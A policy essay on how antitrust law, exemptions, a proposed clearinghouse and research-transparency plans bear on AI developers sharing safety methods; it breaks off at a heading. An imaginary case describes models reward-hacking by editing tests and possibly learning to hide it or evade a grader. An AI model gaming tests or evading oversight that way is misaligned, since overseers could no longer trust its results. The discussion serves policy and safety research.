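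*Agreeing not to compete on safety* is the riskiest of the four. If several developers promise not to introduce a better safeguard before the others, or not to advertise their models as safer, customers have less reason to choose one over another and each company has less reason to improve. A court would probably condemn such a promise outright.

Developers could also agree on a minimum safety standard, such as releasing no model until it passes certain tests. This has a real safety purpose but may restrict output. Felstead examines a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which all developers would pause certain work whenever one company's model showed dangerous capabilities. If each company decided for itself whether to pause, the legal risk would be small. A contract requiring them all to pause could be condemned outright. Developers might instead sign separate contracts with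 the same auditor, each promising to pause when the auditor reported a failure at any of them. Felstead thinks this could still look like a coordinated limit on output, although the auditor's independence and objective tests would help the developers defend it. If a law required the pause, complying would not break antitrust law.

OpenAI's assist clause raises the same issue. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could assist another developer only with that developer's consent. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, a later article for the legal publication Lawfare, Felstead (2026) argues that the resulting contract might count as an agreement between competitors to restrict output.

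### The smog case

The United States has already taken a group of rivals to court over sharing technology that protected the public. By the early 1950s scientists had traced much of the smog in Los Angeles to car exhaust, and local officials were pressing carmakers to reduce it. The carmakers began a joint research programme through their trade body, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. In 1955 they signed an agreement to let each other use their patents on pollution-control equipment without royalties.

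On 10 January 1969 the Justice Department brought a civil case in Los Angeles against the association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It accused them of conspiring since at least 1953 to eliminate competition in developing and installing this equipment. According to the complaint, they had agreed to limit publicity about their research and to install new devices only on a date acceptable to all. They had also agreed to assess outsiders' patents jointly and to take a licence only if the others could get equally good terms, so an inventor could not make the carmakers bid against each other.

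The department described three agreements to delay. One concerned a valve that returns leaking engine gases to the engine to be burned. The carmakers had fitted it to cars sold in California. In 1961 they allegedly agreed not to fit it to cars sold elsewhere until the 1963 models, although they could have done so a year earlier. They then allegedly delayed an improvement to the valve.

The last concerned exhaust devices in California, where state law made them compulsory once officials had certified at least two that worked. The carmakers allegedly agreed in 1964 to try to delay installing the devices until the 1967 models. That June the state certified four devices made by independent companies, which triggered the requirement for the 1966 models. The carmakers soon found they could meet that date with their own equipment.

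The case never went to trial. The carmakers denied the charges, saying cooperation had sped up the work, and in September 1969 they agreed to settle without admitting anything. New York City was among those who objected, because it wanted the evidence to come out in court. A judge approved the settlement that October, and the Supreme Court let it stand in 1970.

The settlement barred the companies from conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment and from making joint statements to regulators about emission standards without permission. They had to end the 1955 agreement and license the patents it covered free to anyone who asked. They could no longer exchange confidential information about applied research on the equipment, but they could still share basic research.

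No court ruled on the facts, so the case does not establish that sharing safety technology is illegal, or even that the carmakers' programme slowed the technology down. It does suggest how sharing could slow development. If every company receives an invention at once, the inventor gains no lead over its rivals. If the companies also promise not to install it early, they lose their remaining reason to hurry. Drivers had little reason to pay for cleaner exhaust anyway, since each car added only a tiny part of the smog. AI customers likewise have little reason to pay for methods that prevent only catastrophes.

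AI developers that pool safety methods could avoid the most damaging parts of the carmakers' alleged scheme by leaving each member free to adopt a method first, to advertise it and to tell regulators that it works. Members need to be free to speak to regulators because regulators often depend on companies to learn what is feasible. In California, only firms outside the arrangement proved the carmakers' timetable wrong. If frontier developers all told a regulator that no reliable monitor existed, an independent company with a working monitor could prove them wrong.

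Under similar limits on confidential research, AI developers might be able to share a finding about why models deceive people but not the training method that stops it. Congress has since made the law more favorable to joint research, so a court might not impose such strict terms today.

In 2021, the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million for a similar arrangement. The Commission found that they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum, even though the technology to do so was available. It did not fine Daimler, which had reported the scheme. The Commission accepted that carmakers may cooperate on technology, but objected to their agreement to hold it back.

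### Guidance, review letters and registration

The main proposals would all make lawful cooperation easier to recognise, but they differ in whom they would protect a company from.

| Remedy | Who provides it | Protection it gives | Whether it covers a joint delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Justice Department and FTC | Shows how federal enforcers expect to act | Only if they choose to address it |
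| Business review letter | Justice Department | States its present intentions on one plan | It could approve, refuse or decline to answer |
| Registration of joint research | Companies, by filing a notice | Limits damages in any antitrust suit | Probably not |
| Statutory safe harbour or exemption | Congress | Can protect against private suits as well | If Congress includes it |

*Agency guidance* is the quickest option. In 2014 the two agencies said that antitrust law should not be a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. They withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in December 2024. Felstead proposes new guidelines that would identify which safety projects the agencies regard as lawful, or at least commit the agencies to judging such projects under the rule of reason. However, guidance does not bind private plaintiffs, and a new administration can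 change it.

A *business review letter* is the Justice Department's reply to a company that has described a plan before carrying it out. The department can say that it does not intend to sue, say that it would sue, or decline to state its intentions. It can still act later, even after a favourable answer. Felstead suggests that developers may have avoided asking because they feared an unclear answer that would invite an investigation. Just Security adds that a review often takes months, and the danger that prompted the request may spread in that time.

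The *National Cooperative Research and Production Act* grew out of a 1984 law that Congress passed because it feared that antitrust suits were discouraging joint research. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures and to bodies that write technical standards. Partners that also notify both federal antitrust agencies can limit any damages to the plaintiff's actual loss, instead of three times that amount. In some cases, the court can also order a losing plaintiff to pay the defendants' legal fees.

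Joint tests of models and shared measures of their robustness would probably qualify. But the partners need a contract, so the law is less useful when a researcher wants to phone a counterpart about a flaw found that morning. The law also excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of products. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, therefore says the law only partly protects companies that want to slow development together. Felstead would amend the law to allow temporary pauses that are tied to specific dangers and open to review.

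### A safe harbour or an exemption

A *safe harbour* protects companies that meet conditions set in advance. The agencies can write one into their guidelines, but it then binds only the agencies. A *statutory exemption* removes defined conduct from the antitrust laws, so private plaintiffs cannot sue over it either. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* warns against using the terms interchangeably, since companies may ask for an exemption when guidance would be enough.

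The precedent is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats and ways to defend against them. The act's future is uncertain because Congress extended it in February 2026 only to the end of September, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Law Reform Institute, a policy group, adapted the act's approach to AI in a draft that Felstead supported in 2025. The institute then advised the sponsors of a bill in Congress, and people who worked on its draft wrote the Just Security article defending that bill.

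The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt companies from antitrust law when they exchange information or assistance in good faith to reduce certain AI risks. These risks include weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, theft or copying by hostile states, and models that deceive or evade the people overseeing them. "Assistance" includes software, data and staff, so the bill could cover sharing a training recipe and the engineer who knows how to use it. Ordinary faults such as hallucination would not qualify unless they created one of the listed risks.

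Companies could also agree to delay a model's development or release if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice of the danger and the planned restriction. They would not have to wait for approval, and the public could not obtain the notice. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to reduce a covered risk. The attorney general could still seek an injunction by showing that their conduct was likely to increase such risks overall.

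The bill's "exclusively" requirement may be hard to meet. The bill allows other purposes only if they are an insubstantial part of the action, and a company that receives help must have internal controls to limit the use of that help for anything else. A jailbreak report fits these terms well, but a method such as human feedback does not, because it makes a model both safer and more attractive to customers. A company also cannot easily stop its engineers from applying what they have learned to the next product. The exemption would therefore protect risk information, which developers already share, more clearly than it would protect their most valuable safety methods.

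The bill also excludes some conduct from its protection for sharing, including price fixing, boycotts and dividing up markets. Those exclusions do not apply to the part on joint delays, so a judge would have to rely on the "exclusive purpose" test to stop companies from using a safety pause to hold back a rival or protect sales of an older model.

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. Members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House of Representatives the same day. One of them, Bob Latta, had already proposed a similar exemption as an amendment to the annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). In September, an unnamed person cited in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) said that the Banks-Schiff proposal had become part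 of a defence bill. Two days later, Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that legislation earlier in the year.

The Senate's defence bill stalled in July, when a vote to begin debate failed, according to Mondaq's *Senate NDAA Provision Seeks To Restrict Defense Industry Stock Buybacks, Shareholder Dividends*. Congress was still working on a final version in November, and at the start of December there was no public sign that it had enacted the exemption. If the current Congress ends in January without enacting it, the sponsors will have to start again.

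### The dispute over an exemption

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" as part of his plan to slow AI development (quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the company saw no need for a waiver to coordinate with Anthropic and Google on safety, which the three had already been doing for several weeks.

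Both could be right, because the companies can probably discuss tests, flaws and safety methods under existing law, but agreeing on how fast to develop models would be much riskier. On 7 October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown. This later request was broader than the one Amodei had described.

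Officials were more open to guidance than to an exemption. In March, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the government wanted to clarify its guidance on collaborations (Eichelberger, 2026, *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says*). His successor, Stanley Woodward, said in September that the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. He offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, but said none had asked (Perfil, *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*). The agencies did not appear to have issued the new guidance by December.

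Woodward's remark casts some doubt on how much antitrust law alone was holding the companies back. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate safety collaboration needed no exemption because the law did not prohibit it. But in-house lawyers have good reason to be careful when a private plaintiff can sue for triple damages, and a single refusal can stop a researcher from calling a rival. Just Security considers antitrust fears a central obstacle but acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. An exemption would remove the legal excuse without giving any company a commercial reason to share.

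Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, objected to companies seeking regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Speaking for himself, he said they were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He worried that large companies would help design rules that newcomers could not afford to follow, while the exemption protected them from antitrust suits. He is probably not hostile to cooperation itself, since he opposed the withdrawal of the collaboration guidelines in 2024.

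Aidan Gomez of Cohere did not want the rules to come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver".

Sharing could entrench the leading developers even if they never intended to exclude anyone. Suppose Congress required every frontier model to pass a test for deception, and the four largest developers shared the only reliable method of passing it only with each other. A smaller company would have to invent its own method or leave the market. The leading developers could do the same damage through the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI if they based a standard on a method that only they had.

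Congress could reduce this danger by exempting only exchanges that any developer may join on equal terms. The smog settlement similarly opened the carmakers' pooled patents to everyone. The Senate bill has no such condition. Smaller developers could use its protection, as Just Security points out, but they would first need to find a company willing to share with them. Requiring open access would help them, but a leader willing to help two established rivals may not be willing to help every company trying to overtake it.

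## A government clearinghouse for safety methods

Even with an antitrust exemption, a developer sharing a safety method would have to decide which rivals to trust and how much to reveal. A clearinghouse could take over much of that work by checking each method, removing what the inventor needs to keep secret and passing on the rest. No government appears to run one for AI safety methods. The United States has similar arrangements for software flaws and airline safety data, and two groups of researchers published related proposals for AI in 2024.

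### One method from deposit to report

The following case, including its companies and figures, is imaginary. Rowan, a frontier developer, trains its models to write software by rewarding code that passes a set of tests. In 12 per cent of training tasks the models hack the reward, usually by editing the tests. Rowan's researchers add a second set of tests that the model cannot see, and a grader that gives no reward for any answer that tampers with the first set. Hacking falls to 1 per cent, but only if the fix is in place from the start of training, because models that have already learned to hack find tricks that the grader misses.

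Rowan *deposits* the method by sending the clearinghouse a description, the grader, 6,000 training tasks, the settings and the results, including failed attempts. Rowan marks the tasks and settings as trade secrets.

The staff then test the method on two open models. It cuts hacking from 10 to 2 per cent in a model at the start of its training, but only from 10 to 8 per cent in one that already hacks. The staff also look for kinds of hacking that the grader cannot detect, in case the model has only learned to hide it. The computing could be cheap, as it was in Chen and colleagues' smaller experiments. Hiring would be harder, because AI companies pay researchers with the necessary skills far more than governments do. A fix that works on open models also may not work on a frontier model, so the staff may need to repeat the test on one of Rowan's.

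Next the staff *remove the sensitive parts*. Rowan's tasks include customers' code and reveal which programming jobs it hopes to automate. The staff replace them with 500 tasks of their own, and replace Rowan's settings with ones that worked on the open model. They test the edited version too, because removing part of a method can stop it from working. Hacking now falls to 3 per cent instead of 2, so the editing did little damage. If hacking had fallen only to 9 per cent, they would have had to ask Rowan to release more.

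The staff *choose the recipients*: two established rivals, and a small developer with weak security.

| Part of the deposit | Established rivals | Small developer | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finding that the fix must come first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The procedure | Yes | Yes | After one year |
| The grader | Yes | Can send answers to the clearinghouse for grading | No |
| The replacement tasks and settings | Yes | Yes | No |
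| Rowan's own tasks and settings | No | No | No |

The public doesn't get the grader because a description of how it works could end up in the training data of later models, which might learn to evade it.

When the staff pass the method on, they also answer the recipients' questions, taking the difficult ones to Rowan without saying who asked. The answers give the recipients some of the know-how that the written description lacks.

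Three months later the rivals *report back*. One has cut hacking from 15 to 4 per cent of tasks. The other has seen no improvement, and the staff discover that it applied the fix halfway through training. Probably nobody would have noticed this mistake if Rowan had just published a paper. But the reports also contain risk information, and a company may not want anyone to know that its models hacked 15 per cent of their tasks. Recipients therefore need confidentiality as much as the inventor does.

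### Choices about the design

*Compulsory or voluntary deposit.* If deposit is voluntary, companies will mostly contribute methods of little commercial value, and Rowan might keep its fix. A compulsory scheme could obtain more valuable methods, but the law would have to specify when a research result is developed enough that a company must hand it over. A low threshold would give the staff more half-finished ideas than they could handle, while a high one would let a company withhold its best work by calling it unfinished. Companies might also do less safety research if they had to share the results. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) similarly suggest in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that some developers may run safety tests less rigorously if they have to disclose the results. A compromise would be to require companies to report what a method achieves, and to buy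 the details of how it works from those willing to sell.

*Immediate or delayed release.* The clearinghouse could base the length of any delay on the severity of the danger, which its staff would have assessed during the check. Software security offers a precedent for a deadline. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) may publish a flaw as early as 45 days after first trying to contact an unresponsive software maker, even if no patch exists. The threat of publication gives the maker a reason to hurry, but an inventor of a safety method would gain from every extension, so the clearinghouse should set a fixed release date when it accepts the deposit.

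*Named or anonymous source.* Anonymity matters to Rowan because its deposit reveals that its models used to hack. But there are so few frontier developers that a recipient may guess the source. If there are five, the recipient can rule itself out, leaving four. If only two of those sell coding models, it has an even chance of guessing correctly. Anonymity also deprives Rowan's researchers of credit. Kolt and colleagues would give the government the source's name and withhold it from other developers where necessary, though they acknowledge that rivals may sometimes work it out.

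*Payment.* A clearinghouse could make payment easier because its staff can judge a method before any rival sees it. It could pay $1 million for a method that passes the check and $500,000 for each developer that reports a measured improvement. Rowan would get $1.5 million at first and another $500,000 once the second rival had applied the fix properly. That would cover some of the research but not the loss of a large commercial lead. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers could instead pay a bond when they join and recover it gradually by taking part in good faith. This would need less public money, but a bond large enough to influence Google might be more than a start-up could afford.

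*Protection from lawsuits and public-records requests.* Rowan's deposit could be used as evidence against it in a lawsuit, just as a written warning from a rival could. Someone harmed by a rival's model that used the fix might also sue Rowan. Kolt and colleagues propose a safe harbour from liability that arises from taking part. It would have to be narrow, or a company could deposit evidence of a danger, release the model anyway and claim protection. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in November 2026 has a similar provision for a board that would investigate cyber incidents. Nobody would face liability based on the board's findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

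The Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records, exempts trade secrets and confidential business information. In 2019 the Supreme Court read this to cover information that a company customarily keeps private, at least if the government has promised to keep it private too. Rowan's recipe would probably qualify, but the staff's own test results may not, so Congress might need to exempt them explicitly. More exemptions would make it harder for outsiders to see whether the clearinghouse works and whether it favours certain companies. The clearinghouse could at least publish how many methods it receives, shares and rejects.

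*Access for small and foreign developers.* Kolt and colleagues propose a reciprocity rule under which only developers that contribute information would receive any. A small company with no methods to offer could contribute test results and reports on how well a method worked. Including foreign developers is harder because American export rules can treat sharing technical information with a foreign national as an export, though they generally exempt published research. A Canadian or French developer might therefore join under a licence, while a Chinese one might receive only published findings.

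### What the existing bodies pass on

The closest existing body by name is the "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" that President Trump ordered on 2 June 2026. The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury Department 30 days to form it in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. Its job is to keep companies from duplicating one another's searches for software flaws, to confirm the flaws they find, and to coordinate repairs and the distribution of patches.

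The government launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. According to the law firm Steptoe, anyone can report a flaw, anonymously or by name, through VINCE, a web platform that Carnegie Mellon University helps to run. CISA's software then screens out duplicates and invalid reports, and those that qualify become cases in VINCE (ExecutiveGov, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). The platform eventually publishes the flaw and any suggested repair.

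Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but mostly does not order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts called the government's promises overblown, though the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first. Volunteers who maintain open-source software told Cybersecurity Dive about a flood of AI-generated bug reports, some startlingly accurate. A clearinghouse for safety methods could be flooded too, because Chen and colleagues' AI agents produced far more failed methods than successful ones, and checking a plausible method takes longer than submitting it.

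Gold Eagle does pass on remedies, in the form of software patches. A patch repairs a program that an attacker could exploit, while Rowan's fix changes how a company trains its models. Everyone who runs the same program can install the same patch, but each developer has to adapt a training method to its own models. The White House (2026) mentioned only software flaws and their repair in its announcement.

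The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed another body, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center led by the Department of Homeland Security. Banking, health care and other industries already have such centres, through which companies warn one another of attacks. The new one would share information about AI-related security threats among operators of critical infrastructure. Those operators mostly use AI rather than develop it, so the plan would not create a channel for frontier developers to exchange training methods.

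The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, comes closer to being a clearinghouse because it works directly with developers. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let it test their major models before and after release. The agreements also provide for joint research on ways to reduce risks. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that those three companies have since agreed to share early versions of their models with the government for tests that the center will lead.

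The centre can help a company improve its safeguards. In 2025 its testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. But none of the published terms provides for the centre to share one developer's safety method with another.

The centre would still be a natural broker, because the same staff can compare how several rivals' models fail. They might notice that one company had solved a problem that another still had, and ask the first for permission to share the solution. But brokering could damage the centre's existing role as a tester. A company that expected testers to pass on its methods might show them less, which the voluntary agreements allow. Giving the brokering to separate staff, with separate access to information, would reduce that risk but lose some of the advantage of having testers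 do it.

### The proposals of 2024

Kolt and colleagues, several of them then at Google DeepMind, published the proposal closest to a clearinghouse for methods. It divides what developers report into three categories. The first covers development and deployment, including training data and plans for new models, and would go only to the government. The second covers risks and harms, and the third covers mitigations, including "alignment techniques" and safeguards. Both would also go to participating developers and independent experts. In one of the paper's examples, a company finds ways to prevent malicious use of its models and shares them with others.

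Rowan's fix is hard to classify. The proposal treats reward functions (the rules that determine what training rewards) as development information, which only the government would see, and explanations of alignment techniques as mitigation information, which rivals would see as well. Rowan's grader fits both categories. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and leave open how much of an alignment technique other developers should receive. The most useful part of many safety methods therefore has no clear category, and somebody would have to decide case by case whether rivals should see it.

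*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, published the same year by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, proposed that a government coordinator collect evidence of such capabilities in AI models, under voluntary or mandatory reporting. The coordinator would pass important reports to "defenders" who could prepare for the danger. If a developer found that its model could help people design pathogens, for instance, the coordinator might alert health agencies and companies that sell synthetic DNA. This would get risk information quickly to the people who need it, but most of them would not be training AI models. A clearinghouse for methods could receive and sort reports the same way, but its staff would also have to test remedies.

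Government policy has since moved away from compulsory reporting. President Biden's 2023 executive order required some developers to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. His June 2026 order lets developers choose whether to give the government early access to their models, CGTN reports. That order also rules out using its provisions on model access to create a mandatory licensing scheme.

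According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act to expand the reporting of safety incidents. Her new version would also add disclosure and audit duties for developers whose AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. These measures would extend the 2024 proposals on risk information, but nobody in government appears to have taken up the suggestion that rivals should receive one another's mitigations.

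### What made airlines share

The most successful model for a clearinghouse may be the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), which the Federal Aviation Administration and the airline industry began in 2007. Airlines contribute data from aircraft recorders and voluntary reports by pilots and other staff. MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, combines the data and removes identifying details. The programme has more than 40 member airlines, which operate about 99 per cent of American airline flights. An airline can compare its record with the average but cannot look up a named competitor.

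Pooling data is useful because dangerous events are rare. Suppose an instrument error occurs once in 200,000 flights. An airline with 100,000 flights a year would see it about once every two years and might attribute it to chance. Forty airlines of that size would together see 20 cases a year, enough to look for a common cause. When pooled data showed clusters of warnings that aircraft were too close to the ground, the FAA could change the routes or altitudes that led to them.

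Airlines also have good reasons to take part. A crash can frighten passengers away from every airline, and airlines don't usually compete by claiming to be safer than others. The FAA generally does not punish them for problems they disclose through its voluntary programmes, except for deliberate or criminal acts. Federal rules also protect much of the data from public-records requests. Pilots are more willing to report their mistakes when their employers and the regulator have promised not to punish them for honest ones.

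These conditions would help an AI clearinghouse obtain reports of failures, but would help less with methods. Airlines mostly send ASIAS information about risks, such as a confusing runway sign, which doesn't help rivals sell tickets. Rowan's fix could help a rival sell coding models. Many airlines also fly the same types of aircraft, so a lesson from one often applies directly to another. It is also much easier to keep a contributor anonymous among 40 airlines than among five frontier developers.

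Even an established safety system can fail to act on the information it collects. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators later found 15,214 occasions in little more than three years when helicopters and airliners near the same airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. This information had been available before the crash. An AI clearinghouse could similarly distribute a good method that no developer adopts, so someone would have to read the reports on its use and follow up on missing ones.

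### What made companies share cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a closer legal model because it covers remedies as well as warnings. It lets companies share "defensive measures", which are techniques that detect, prevent or mitigate threats to a computer system or weaknesses in it. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that, besides the antitrust exemption, the act protects companies from certain lawsuits, keeps what they share confidential and limits how regulators can use it. A monitor that stops an AI agent from breaking into a computer would probably qualify, but Rowan's fix might not, because a model that cheats on its training tests doesn't necessarily threaten anyone's computer security.

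Companies had reasons besides this protection to share information about threats. The same attackers often target many companies. A warning about a malicious web address takes little effort to send, and the recipient can add the address to its filters within minutes. None of this applies to a training recipe, which its inventor has paid to develop and a rival may need weeks to adapt.

Legal protection also did not guarantee that companies and agencies would keep contributing. In 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the number of threat indicators shared through the department's automated system had fallen by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, although the act was in force throughout. Much of the fall occurred because one federal agency had stopped contributing over security concerns.

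The law expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods in government funding bills. It has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The most recent extension runs to 11 December 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

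A longer renewal has support in both parties, but Senator Rand Paul has blocked it as chairman of the responsible Senate committee. He wants an amendment to stop officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech (Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026)). Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the act with the cybersecurity agency, which has the same initials, CISA.

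The House passed a defence bill that would extend the act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. Thirty-five business associations asked Congress to keep that provision in the final version, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In early December, congressional negotiators were still discussing a funding bill to follow the one that expires on 11 December.

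People who depend on the act disagree about how much the uncertainty matters. A senior White House official said Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange information about attacks, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or expanding what they share. His members already have contracts and years of practice with one another, while a clearinghouse for AI methods would have to recruit companies without either.

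Temporary protection also works poorly for safety methods because transferring one takes months. Under the 2015 act, information that companies shared before a lapse stays protected, which is enough for a single warning about an attack. But Rowan's rivals would keep sending questions, test results and failure reports for months after the deposit. If a similar law protected Rowan's deposit in November and expired on 11 December, the reports its rivals sent in February would be unprotected.

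## Legal duties to open research to rivals

A law could also open research to rivals directly, without a clearinghouse to choose what each receives. The broadest proposal, total research transparency, would show the whole world nearly everything an AI researcher can see. A compulsory licence is much narrower and would let a rival use one patented invention in return for payment. The main laws on frontier AI only make companies describe their safety work, usually in too little detail for a rival to copy it.

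### What Plan A would make public

The AI Futures Project became known in 2025 for AI 2027, a scenario in which a race between AI developers ends in disaster. As Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, the group released *AI 2040* (subtitled "Plan A") on 9 July 2026 as a proposal for avoiding that outcome. It is also a scenario, but the group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, from 2030 to 2040.

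Plan A would separate the data centres that run finished models for customers from those that train new ones. Companies would still own both. Each centre that trains models would keep two stores of information. The first would hold the model weights, the models' internal activity, some of the training data and some of the settings. No human could look inside it, not even the company's own researchers. The second would hold everything else, such as code, prompts and the models' written reasoning. Anyone could ask for material from the second store, and a copy of anything that left the centre would go into a free public database.

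To keep the weights from leaking, the plan would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte per second and auction the bandwidth. Copying out a model with a trillion weights of two bytes each, or two terabytes, would take about 23 days even if nobody else used the connection, while ten megabytes of training code would take ten seconds. A thief would also have to disguise the weights as something harmless, since everyone could see what was leaving.

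Besides reading the research, any member of the public could rent computing power in a research centre and experiment on partly trained models, with the same access as the company's own staff. Customers' conversations with finished models would not become public.

Under this plan, Rowan, the imaginary developer that found a way to reduce reward hacking, would have to share its method. A rival would see the grader, the order of the steps and the failed runs, which show that the fix works only from the start of training. It might not see Rowan's 6,000 training tasks, if those were in the closed store. The rival would get the procedure, part of the recipe and much of the know-how that companies rarely write down, and could rent computing power to work out the rest. Nobody would have to decide whether Rowan's fix counted as a safety method, because capability research would be just as open.

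The plan gives several reasons for this much openness. Regulators now get most of their technical advice about the newest models from the companies they regulate, while outside experts cannot see the evidence. More researchers could work on safety if they had access to the latest models. Openness would also make it harder for a company or a government to train a hidden loyalty into a model that others depend on.

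The authors also expect openness to weaken the race. Many researchers want models to keep reasoning in text people can read, but each company has a reason to explore designs that abandon readable text, in case a competitor does so first. If every company could see the others' research, each would know whether anyone was trying this, and none could keep the resulting advantage for long. Being first could still help, though, since competitors would need time to copy a design and train a model with it.

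### Why the plan involves China

A proposed agreement for the United States and China to slow AI development together includes total research transparency. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked what those companies were doing, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the plan. Kokotajlo and his co-authors estimate that about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare to one another. They expect the monitoring equipment to add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre.

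The agreement could work without total openness. Each government would need to see how the other's data centres were being used, but inspectors could check this without publishing anything. Plan A accepts that a less open system would be consistent with the rest of its proposals. Total openness depends much more on the agreement, because published algorithms would help secret projects, and Plan A's main protection against this is to slow the discovery of new algorithms everywhere. If the United States opened its companies' research without an agreement, Chinese developers could use American methods and owe nothing in return.

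This matters because a president might not begin with an agreement. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He argues that this would slow China too, since Chinese developers build largely on American progress. But if Congress included total openness in that first step, Chinese developers would have more to build on. The authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at only 5 to 20 per cent.

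### Three less open alternatives

The paper compares its preferred system with three others. In *filtered transparency*, researchers work inside a guarded area with American and Chinese auditors. Redacted reports can leave, as can researchers at the end of a stay. *Algorithmic security* is stricter. Researchers and auditors cannot leave or send messages out, and only finished models go to the data centres that serve customers. The third is a ban on all AI research that needs large amounts of computing power.

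The first three rows below follow the authors' own comparison, and the fourth adds their estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak.

| Trade-off | Total research transparency | Filtered transparency | Algorithmic security | Halt to large-scale research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it keep algorithms from the most capable foreign spies? | No | Partly, depending on redactions | Maybe | No new algorithms to protect |
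| Does it allow new training runs? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| How well informed is public debate about whether models are safe? | Very | Depends on redactions | Not informed | No new models to debate |
| Share of algorithmic progress that leaks | About 67% | About 47% | About 14% | No estimate |

The authors call their estimates very rough and say they are not security experts. If the numbers are about right, filtered transparency would still leak nearly half of all algorithmic progress, mostly through what researchers remember when they go home. Total openness would leak another 20 percentage points, leaving about a third unleaked, partly because some progress takes the form of large datasets.

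Under filtered transparency, a rival would learn of a safety method only if an auditor put it in a report or a researcher passed it on. Auditors would see the work of several companies, so they could pass methods between them if their rules allowed it. Algorithmic security would give customers a safer model without telling other developers how to build one. A halt would leave companies with the methods they had already found, but it would stop them from training the more dangerous models that need better ones.

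The paper favours openness over the closed systems because it treats bad regulation as a greater danger than secret projects. Someone who expects governments to regulate badly even with good information, or who thinks a secret project could catch up quickly, would have reason to choose a closed system.

The authors admit that total openness could discourage some safety research. A company that tested its models for deception could not hide an embarrassing result, so it might run fewer tests or choose ones it expected them to pass. They also expect the leading companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose the plan.

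### How METR negotiates for information

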